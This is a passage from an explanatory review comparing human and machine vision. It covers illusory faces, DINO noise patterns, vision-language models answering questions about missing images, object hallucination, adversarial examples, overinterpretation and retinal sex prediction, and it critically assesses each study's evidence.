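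That method used an image generator to make each cloud look more like one of nine animals. It kept a result only if OneFormer recognised the animal and the picture still closely resembled the original cloud, which happened for 23 of the 250. Horovicz and colleagues regard the detectors' failure as a lack of imagination, but the detectors were right by the standard of how people would label the photographs. The survey was about which animals people could see, and people who see a sheep in a cloud would still label the photograph "cloud".

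Faces allow a closer comparison because in 2024 Hamilton and colleagues published FacesInThings, a large dataset of photographs of everyday objects in which people see a face. Annotators recorded whether each face looked like a human, an animal, a cartoon character, an alien or monster, or none of these.

*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) used 4,522 of these faces. The annotators had judged 1,114 of them human-like and 3,408 something else. RetinaFace, a program built to find real faces, responded to only 1.1 per cent of the faces. YOLOv8, a general object detector, reported a person in 8.6 per cent, but did so about as often for pieces of background from the same photographs.

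They then gave six models the annotators' five categories to choose from. The category descriptions were "a human face", "an animal face", similar phrases for cartoons and aliens, and "none of the above". Three of the models were generative vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM), and two were versions of CLIP. The sixth, a ViT-B/16, processes no text, so it assigned each picture to the category whose annotated examples the picture most resembled.

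The main test used 400 faces that the annotators had not judged human-like. For each one, Chen and colleagues made three control images from the same photograph. The first was the face cut into an 8 × 8 grid with the tiles shuffled, which keeps the colours and fine texture but destroys the arrangement. The second was a square of background from elsewhere in the photograph, and the third was a plain patch in the face's average colour. The table gives the percentage of each kind of image that the models called "human", with photographs of real faces for comparison.

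| Model | Face-like region | Shuffled tiles | Background | Plain colour | Real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 59.0 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 51.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 86.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 86.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | not tested |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | not tested |

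LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL each called more than half of the face-like regions human, and only the controls showed how they differed. LLaVA-1.5's rate fell as the arrangement disappeared, so its answer depended at least partly on the face. Qwen2-VL's rate rose to 100 per cent on plain colour. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the plain patches in a few words, it described a person every time, so the list of categories was not the only cause. It also answered "human" when it received the question with no image, even after they moved "human" to the end of the list. The rate on face-like regions alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model responds to faces, and the drop from those regions to the controls is much better evidence.

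SmolVLM gave few "human" answers, but almost all of them were for intact face-like regions, and it recognised nearly every real face. In that respect it was the closest of the six models to people, who rarely confuse an illusory face with a real one. But it probably saw too little in the non-human faces. It labelled nearly nine in ten of all the faces "other", whereas the annotators had read about three-fifths of the non-human faces as animals, cartoons or aliens.

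CLIP ViT-B/32 called shuffled tiles human more often than real faces. CLIP always picks the closest description, and hardly any image resembles the phrase "none of the above". Chen and colleagues replaced the single description of each category with four, so that "other" included, for example, "a texture or pattern that is not a face". The share of images called human then fell from 86.0 to 22.0 per cent for shuffled tiles and from 31.0 per cent to zero for plain colour, but rose to 36.2 per cent for face-like regions. Since the images were the same, much of the original result came from the list of labels.

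The wording mattered just as much for LLaVA-1.5. Given only the category names, it called 11.0 per cent of the face-like regions human. The rate was 96.2 per cent when the question said that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. With that wording, it also called 100 per cent of the shuffled-tile and plain-colour images human. A suggestion also makes people report faces in noise, but they still answer "no" to most of the images.

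Chen and colleagues suspect that models answer "human" rather than "animal" or "cartoon" because they learn the word "face" from captions in which it nearly always refers to a person's face. In both versions of CLIP, the embedding of "a face" is closer to "a human face" than to any of the other descriptions. The vision-only model rarely answered "human", which fits this explanation, but it had the annotators' own readings to copy, which could also explain the difference.

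The generative models in this study are small and old, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and all six models ran on a laptop, so the percentages may not be typical of current systems. The controls would work with any model that answers questions about images. Chen and colleagues did not try them on people.

### Patterns that a network adds to noise

Lin and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the observer's template in networks that do not output labels. DINO and its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. They compute features for each patch of an image, which other programs can use to find or outline objects.

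Neighbouring patches of white noise are unrelated, so their features should not form a pattern across the image. Lin and colleagues found the directions in which the features varied most and mapped each patch's value along those directions to its position in the image. The maps showed a weak gradient from top to bottom for DINO, a pattern aligned with a grid for DINOv2 and smooth waves for DINOv3.

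To measure how much of this comes from the network rather than from the particular noise, they compared its responses to eight noise images. A response here means all the patch features for one image, after subtracting their average. Let $A$ be the mean of the first four responses, $B$ the mean of the other four, and $S$ the mean squared size of all eight. The pareidolia index is

$$\kappa = \frac{A \cdot B}{S}$$

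The dot means multiplying $A$ and $B$ entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the response to image $i$ consists of a fixed pattern $P$ and a part $E_i$ that depends on the noise. The noise-dependent parts of the two halves are unrelated, so their products roughly cancel, and the numerator is about $\|P\|^2$. The denominator is about $\|P\|^2$ plus the average of $\|E_i\|^2$. The index is therefore the share of the response that does not depend on the noise. It is 1 if the network responds identically to every noise image and 0 if no part of the response recurs.

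DINO scored low and its successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, scored high, apparently because they were trained differently. DINO learns to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph, so its training target applies to the image as a whole. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also learn to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones, which encourages them to fill in content that is not in their input.

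A comparison by Lin and colleagues supports this account. They trained two networks with the same data, design and schedule, one with a patch-level target and one without. The recurring pattern appeared in the middle layers of both networks but stayed strong to the last layer only in the one with the patch-level target. The pattern also faded when they removed that target from a network already trained with it.

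The pattern affects ordinary photographs too. In the medium-sized DINOv3, 2 per cent of the feature directions held 65 per cent of the variation between patches. A program that groups patches by similarity therefore tends to follow the pattern the network adds instead of the outlines of objects. On one standard set of photographs, such a program located an object correctly in 42.5 per cent of cases. Lin and colleagues found those few directions using only a noise image, and scaling them down raised the figure to 68.1 per cent.

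"Pareidolia" is a loose analogy here, because a recurring pattern in features is not a report of an object, and a smooth wave does not look like an object. The analogy is also loose because the human template depends on people saying "yes" to some noise images and "no" to others, whereas the index measures the part of the response that is the same for all the images.

### Questions about a missing image

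A harder test for a generative model is to ask about an image without supplying one. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them as text alone. The questions covered 20 subjects, including medicine, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. GPT-5 judged the answers. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

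Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a full Texas licence plate number and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both added matching anatomical detail.

Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in such tests, raised most models' rates to between 90 and 100 per cent. The problem appeared less often on the companies' chat websites than through their programming interfaces, probably because the websites have extra safeguards. Adding a line that said the message had one attachment removed the difference.

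Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing skin photograph, heart trace, brain scan, chest X-ray or tissue slide, 200 times for each type of image. "Normal" and a refusal to diagnose were among the most common outcomes, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. The prompt falsely said that an image was attached, so it tested how the model would behave after a failed upload rather than how it behaves without being misled.

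The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which all now have successors. There is no good reason to assume that newer models are immune, because in some cases the latest version of a model had a higher mirage rate than the one before.

### Perception or guesswork?

Even when a model describes a photograph that is missing, many of its answers are correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy.

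That figure needs careful interpretation, because the test instructions required an answer and most of the questions were multiple-choice. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8 per cent without images and 61.5 per cent with them, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy. With five options, random guessing would score 20 per cent. Counting only the accuracy above that level, the model kept about 57 per cent, which is still a large share for a test meant to measure vision.

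The best evidence that text alone can produce such scores comes from a model with no vision. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away the answers.

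Asadi and colleagues nevertheless think that more than ordinary guessing is involved. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse in most subjects than when they didn't mention the missing image. They infer that the model has two modes, and that when it assumes an image exists, it can use cues that it does not use when guessing openly. However, they also asked for a written reason when they asked for a guess, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

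Asadi and colleagues propose removing from each test every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three tests. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, with images, dropped from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, which is below chance. The low score does not prove that the model cannot use the images, because the procedure also removes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those on which the wrong options looked most attractive. They therefore recommend the cleaned tests only for comparing models.

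Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that mirages sometimes arise because a model answers directly from regularities in the text, and sometimes because it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They used simple classifiers called probes to look for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models. They treated an answer given with the image as a probable mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without it. They compared these with answers to reworded versions of the same question for which the model, without the image, had said that it could not see anything.

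Probes given the difference in activity between two such answers identified the probable mirage in 96 to 97 per cent of cases on a set of radiology questions. They were less accurate on tests where the text contains more clues to the answer. Probes given only one answer at a time reached 72 to 75 per cent on the same radiology questions.

The results show that something inside the models differs between the two kinds of answer, but they don't show that it is an imaginary picture. A model that reads an image properly will also give the same answer with and without the image if its guess without it happened to be right. The probes also found no trace of mirages in the part of the model that processes the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis for later experiments to test.

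### Objects that are not in the picture

Expectations from text also affect answers when an image is present. An answer that mentions an object the image does not contain is usually called an object hallucination. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, but LLaVA-1.5 answers that there are seven. The model outputs the same number without the picture.

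Ren and colleagues tested whether the fault lies in the part of the model that processes images or the part that produces text. They collected yes-or-no questions about objects, all of which LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and checked whether its image-processing part, which comes from CLIP, matched the picture to the object's name. This gave the right answer in 83 per cent of cases, and they conclude that the model's vision is mostly sound.

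Their other figures weaken that conclusion. They report a precision of 83.7 per cent and a recall of 98.3 per cent for CLIP. If "positive" means that the object is present, as it usually does, these figures fit an accuracy of 83 per cent only if the object was present in about 82 per cent of cases. In that case, LLaVA-1.5's errors in this set were mostly missed objects, and CLIP was right only about 15 per cent of the time when the object was absent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 can miss an object its vision encoder has detected, but it provides little evidence about cases where the model reports an object that isn't there.

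A second experiment has this problem less, if at all. Ren and colleagues compared the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gave to possible next words with and without the image. The two sets were much more alike when the answer was wrong than when it was right, as one would expect if wrong answers depend more on the text.

Their remedy uses the same comparison. If $l_m$ is the model's score for a word with the image and $l_u$ its score without, they replace $l_m$ with

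$$l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. Suppose that "seven" scores 5 with the image and 5 without, while "six" scores 4 with the image and 2 without. With $\alpha = 1$, "seven" stays at 5 and "six" rises to 6, so the answer changes. Ren and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 6.45 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 7.21 for Qwen-VL on a test of object hallucination, with no further training. The method can only help when the model has some response to the image to amplify.

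### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way vision-language models learn. Training penalises a model by $-\ln p$, as it does a classifier, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average penalty of $H(A \mid Q)$, which is the uncertainty about the answer given the question alone. The best model that uses the image has $H(A \mid Q, V)$. The difference is

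$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

A model gains less from looking at an image when the answer is easier to predict. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" half of the time, a model that ignores the image has an average penalty of 0.69. If the answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, the penalty is only 0.33, and even perfect vision could not lower it by more than that. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so nothing in training discourages the model from answering them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. Since people tend to photograph and scan what is noteworthy, that would also explain why models diagnose disease so often when a medical image is missing.

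The TIDE training method has two stages. The first adjusts the link between the vision and language parts of the model so that the correct image matches a question better than other images do. In the second, the model receives each question in turn with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from a different field. It learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

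Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, some of which they trained more than once. The models gave mirages for 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rate on blank images fell from 73.9 to 0.4 per cent. For wrong images from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray, it fell only from 37.5 to 24.4 per cent. A model can easily reject a blank image without reading the question, but to reject the wrong X-ray it must check whether the picture shows what the question asks about.

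The improvement depended on the kinds of example in the training data. Extra training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent. Adding blank images solved the problem for blank images, but the model still gave mirages for 91.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the overall rate at 77.3 per cent. With all four kinds of image, the overall rate was 6.1 per cent. Apparently, teaching a model to refuse doesn't make it cautious in general, and it needs examples in which the image itself is blank or wrong.

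The evidence for the first stage is weaker. Used alone, this stage raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0 to 72.6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues prove a mathematical guarantee for it, but the guarantee applies to a different formula from the one they used in the main experiments.

The training also makes models decline questions they could have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals on correct images rose from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent on average, and individual training runs ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9 per cent, but the model refused 44.3 per cent of the valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9 to 35.9 per cent.

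Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the evidence was missing reduced mirages to 7.0 per cent, but the model then refused 38.0 per cent of valid questions. A separate program that checked whether the image matched the question prevented mirages in this model about as well as TIDE did. It preserved fewer correct answers because it can only block answers, not improve them.

Without special training, larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family had lower mirage rates: 45.0 per cent at 7 billion parameters, 38.6 at 32 billion and 28.1 at 72 billion. TIDE lowered the rates of the two larger models to about 10 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues warn that all these rates are probably too high. When people checked a sample of the answers, they agreed with only about 60 per cent of the automatic judge's mirage verdicts, although the judge missed very few real mirages.

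## Do models use image detail that people do not notice?

Image classifiers respond to evidence in photographs that is too faint for people to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered this when they changed classifiers' labels by altering photographs too slightly for anyone to see. Networks of different designs often mislabeled the same altered photographs, so the cause could not be a quirk of one network.

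### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a very simple classifier has this weakness. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring sign. Digital images usually store 256 levels for each value, so the smallest change is 1/255, which is far too little to notice.

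Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes raises the score, so they add up:

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n = \frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of value $i$, $n$ is the number of values, $m$ is the average size of the weights and $\varepsilon$ is the change to each value. Suppose the score measures how far "toaster" leads "husky" and was −3 for the original photograph. The changes raise it to 2.9. If those are the only two categories, the classifier's confidence in "husky" falls from 95 to 5 per cent.

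Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided whether each value went up or down, and every weight had a size of 0.01, the score would typically move by only about 0.015.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, partly because designers choose components that make them easy to train. To test this, they introduced the fast gradient sign method:

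$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the training penalty for image $x$ with correct label $y$. Its gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would increase the penalty. The method then shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the penalty, in one step. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST digits, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A shift of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

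Training on random noise hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training, which adds new adversarial examples to the training set as the network learns, cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent, although the network's average confidence when wrong was still 81.4 per cent. Most later defences build on this method, which can also teach a network to ignore changes that matter to people.

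In its strict form, the linear account assumes that a photograph and its adversarial example lie in the same region of inputs, because a ReLU network is exactly linear only within a single region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found instead that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. Tiny changes can still add up across many regions if most of them move the score in the same direction. More seriously, the account does not explain why a network would give weight to such faint detail.

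### Noise or evidence?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the faint detail people miss predicts the correct label even in photographs the network has never processed, so it is not just an accident of the training images. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint pattern that predicts "cat" is as useful to a classifier as a pair of ears.

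They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two categories, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is also robust if it remains useful after the worst alteration $\delta$ within the permitted size:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

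Suppose a feature and a label are each either +1 or −1, and they match in 80 per cent of images. Their product averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. If an invisible alteration can flip the feature's sign in any image, the average can be driven down to −1. Such a feature is called non-robust because it helps the classifier on ordinary photographs but misleads it on adversarial ones.

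To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all seemed mislabelled. For example, they slightly altered the pixels of a dog photograph until an ordinary network labelled it "cat", then added it to a new training set as a cat, although people would still see a dog. After doing this to every image in the original training set, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

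In one version, they chose each new label at random. In another, they used a fixed rule, so every dog might be relabelled as a cat and every cat as a ship. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test photographs that the new networks labelled correctly.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3 | 87.9 |
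| Altered towards a category set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. With random labels, the visible objects had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned to recognise cats from the faint alterations. The lower score under the fixed rule, 43.7 per cent, is stronger evidence, because a network that learned from the visible objects in that training set would label real dogs "cat" and get nearly everything wrong.

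The theory also explains why one adversarial example can fool several networks. If the faint features are in the photographs themselves, networks trained separately will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

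They also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both normal and adversarial photographs. At least some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, not the training method.

Critics have since narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from robust features, the kind that survive an attack, because the alterations also add a little of them. This objection is weaker for the fixed-rule experiment, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so predictive features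 can explain only some adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the others "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular network's weights.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and it denies that they are real features in this sense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may respond to small but telling details that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This hypothesis is compatible with the relabelling results.

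The experiment is convincing evidence that photographs in these datasets contain faint patterns that predict their labels. However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the result does not show that the patterns would predict the labels of photographs collected in another way.

### Labels from a twentieth of the pixels

Classifiers can also base confident predictions on meaningless scraps of an unaltered image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) call this overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5 per cent of the pixels remained (about 51 of 1,024).

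A ResNet18 labelled 94.8 per cent of these remnants correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the full photographs, and was slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people who saw remnants from the three networks in the study named 19.2 per cent of them correctly. They probably got even that many right because of clues such as the colour blue, which suggests an aeroplane, a ship or a bird.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9 per cent of an image to reach 90 per cent confidence, and the pixels it needed were often near the border. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

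Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants are real statistical patterns in the datasets, because new networks trained only on remnants labelled test remnants about as well as other networks labelled full photographs. The way they chose the pixels weakens this conclusion. The procedure kept whichever pixels supported one network's answer, so the selection itself may reveal that answer. A second ResNet18, identical except for its random starting values, labelled only 25.8 per cent of the first one's remnants correctly. A cleaner test in the same study used 5 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, and networks trained on those were about 51 per cent accurate, five times the rate of guessing. A few scattered pixels therefore carry considerable information, though much less than the main result suggests.

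An adversarially trained network also overinterpreted CIFAR-10 images, so a network that resists small alterations does not necessarily rely on the object. Averaging several networks helped, since the combined classifier needed more pixels to reach the same confidence. Deleting a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing had a similar effect. It lowered the ResNet18's accuracy on normal photographs from 95.2 to 94.2 per cent, but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent.

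### Coarse and fine detail

Researchers can also study the scale at which people and networks pick up detail. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across an image. Broad bands of light and dark have a low frequency, while the weave of a cloth has a high one. A range of frequencies is one octave wide if its highest frequency is double its lowest.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which spatial frequencies matter for naming objects. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced their contrast to 20 per cent and added noise in one octave at a time, from coarse blotches to fine grain. Fourteen people, with no time limit, and 76 networks then sorted the images into 16 basic categories such as "dog" and "truck". For each octave, the researchers found how much noise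 reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and took its width at half height as the range of frequencies the observer was sensitive to.

The human range was 1.00 octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns found about the same width. The networks' ranges ran from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, in which the highest frequency was about 63 times the lowest. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to hinder people can therefore stop a network from recognising an object.

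Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing this range might make networks more robust, but their data are mixed. In a series of ResNet-50 networks with increasing adversarial training, the range widened as resistance to attack rose.

The method also does not measure exactly which frequencies a network uses, because noise at a certain frequency may disrupt a network that did not need that frequency to recognise the object. Researchers can instead remove frequencies from the photograph itself, but Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods give different results in people. People's narrow range also does not mean that they can't see other frequencies. They can see the weave of a cloth, but noise that hides such fine detail does not stop them from recognising a chair.

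### Are people blind to the detail?

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether image alterations designed to fool networks also affect people (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They gave each of ten networks a layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does, and then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They shifted pixel values by 32 levels out of 255. People can notice a shift of this size, but it does not normally change what they think the picture shows.

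The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten flashes of a random pattern to interrupt visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, they also saw photographs in which only the alteration was turned upside down. This kept the amount of distortion the same but removed almost all of its effect on networks.

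People made more mistakes with the genuine alterations than with the upside-down versions. Accuracy was lower for 22 of 35 people on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. In another test, neither label was right. For example, when the picture showed an aeroplane altered towards "dog", people chose "dog" over "cat" more than half the time. This bias was clear only in their faster answers.

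In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a first experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so it probably uses the same data. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with genuine alterations than with upside-down ones, a medium-sized effect of 0.66 standard deviations. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5 per cent with genuine alterations and 8.9 per cent with upside-down ones. The researchers concede that a large alteration might simply cover up details that people need.

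Their main experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller alterations, of 2 to 16 levels, and setting no time limit. Each involved nearly 400 people, who saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. One version of an omelette might be altered to push the networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the version that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others. On average, they chose the version altered towards the object they were looking for about 56 per cent of the time.

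At the smallest alteration, 2 levels out of 255, people chose the expected version 52 per cent of the time. A network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. The human effect is real but tiny, at 0.18 standard deviations. One person would have to make about 2,500 choices before a researcher could tell a rate of 52 per cent from guessing with reasonable certainty.

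People gave different answers about the same two images when the question changed. This weakens an objection from Dujmović and colleagues, who had warned that agreement between people and networks often depends on the choice of images and answers. People also agreed more with some networks than with others. When asked which of two altered images looked more like a certain category, they chose the one made with a transformer over the one made with a convolutional network 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The transformer's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects more closely.

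People are therefore sensitive to the detail but give it very little weight. It can affect their choice between two versions of an omelette image when nothing else separates them. When participants had to name a single altered image, they made few errors even at 16 levels. A network can give the same detail more weight than the object.

### How robust are current classifiers?

Twelve years of research have reduced this weakness but not removed it. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". The alterations that fool networks do not fool people, according to the paper. But people have never faced an equally well-designed attack, because nobody can calculate the most harmful alteration for a human brain as they can for a network. Elsayed and colleagues also left open the possibility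 that people are vulnerable to alterations nobody has found yet.

The paper attributes the remaining gap to a mismatch in dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong to a category. If a network allows far more kinds of variation than people do, its category will contain vast numbers of images that people would exclude. According to the paper, closing this gap is probably necessary to solve the problem.

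Progress on the standard tests is also a limited guide to human-like vision. The public ranking RobustBench measures how many ImageNet photographs a classifier still labels correctly when an attack may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255. The 17 classifiers that fell short of human agreement in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues all ranked in its top 24 in February 2025. They had learned to keep the same label when an ordinary photograph changes slightly, but this does not determine where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should be for images that have changed more.

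### When extra detail is knowledge

Human labels are usually the best available standard for naming objects. Other labels come from a source outside the image, so a model can be right about something that people cannot see. The best-known example is a person's sex, which networks can predict from a photograph of the retina.

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) describes models trained on data from 284,335 patients. They estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. This AUC means that, given a random photograph of a woman and one of a man, the models could tell which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

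Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, repeated the task with a tool that requires no programming. Their model reached an AUC of 0.93 and was right in 86.5 per cent of cases, although retina specialists cannot readily do the task. It was also right for 77.0 per cent of photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

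Korot and colleagues then tested the model on 252 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, whose photographs came from a different camera. Accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent, mostly because it was only 69.4 per cent for patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. For the others it was 85.4 per cent, nearly as high as before. This is good evidence that the model uses something about eyes rather than about one camera or clinic, but it is not conclusive, because both datasets were British and Korot and colleagues could not rule out that some patients were in both. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) found a lower AUC of 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a mixed population of patients, so the 0.97 should not be taken as typical of clinical practice.

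Researchers have identified some of the details the models may be using. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that measurements such as colour, the shape of the optic disc and the position of blood vessels predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. For instance, women's retinas reflected more green and blue light, and their optic discs were more oval. These measurements do not predict sex as well as the networks do, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

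Models can also rely on artefacts that people see easily. Carter and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that scored well on its test images but based its decisions on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had placed a ruler next to a mark when they already suspected cancer, so the ruler predicted the diagnosis without being part of the disease. Whether people can see a cue is therefore a poor guide to whether it is an artefact.

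It is more useful to ask why the cue is correlated with the label. The extra detail is knowledge if the correlation comes from the thing itself, as it seems to with sex and the retina, and an artefact if it comes from how someone collected or labelled the images. High accuracy on test images from the same source cannot distinguish the two, because those images contain the same artefacts, such as rulers. Researchers have to test the model on images from other cameras, clinics or countries, or remove the suspected cue and check whether the predicted label changes.

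By this standard, the faint features that Ilyas and colleagues found are still unclassified. They predict the labels of new photographs from the same collections, but some may be fine traces of fur and whiskers, while others may come from how people took, chose or compressed the pictures. The bamboo in the panda photographs is a mixed case. Pandas live among bamboo and eat it, so the cue will often work outside the dataset, but it will fail for a panda in the snow or a bamboo grove without pandas.

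## Which differences do models ignore that people rely on?

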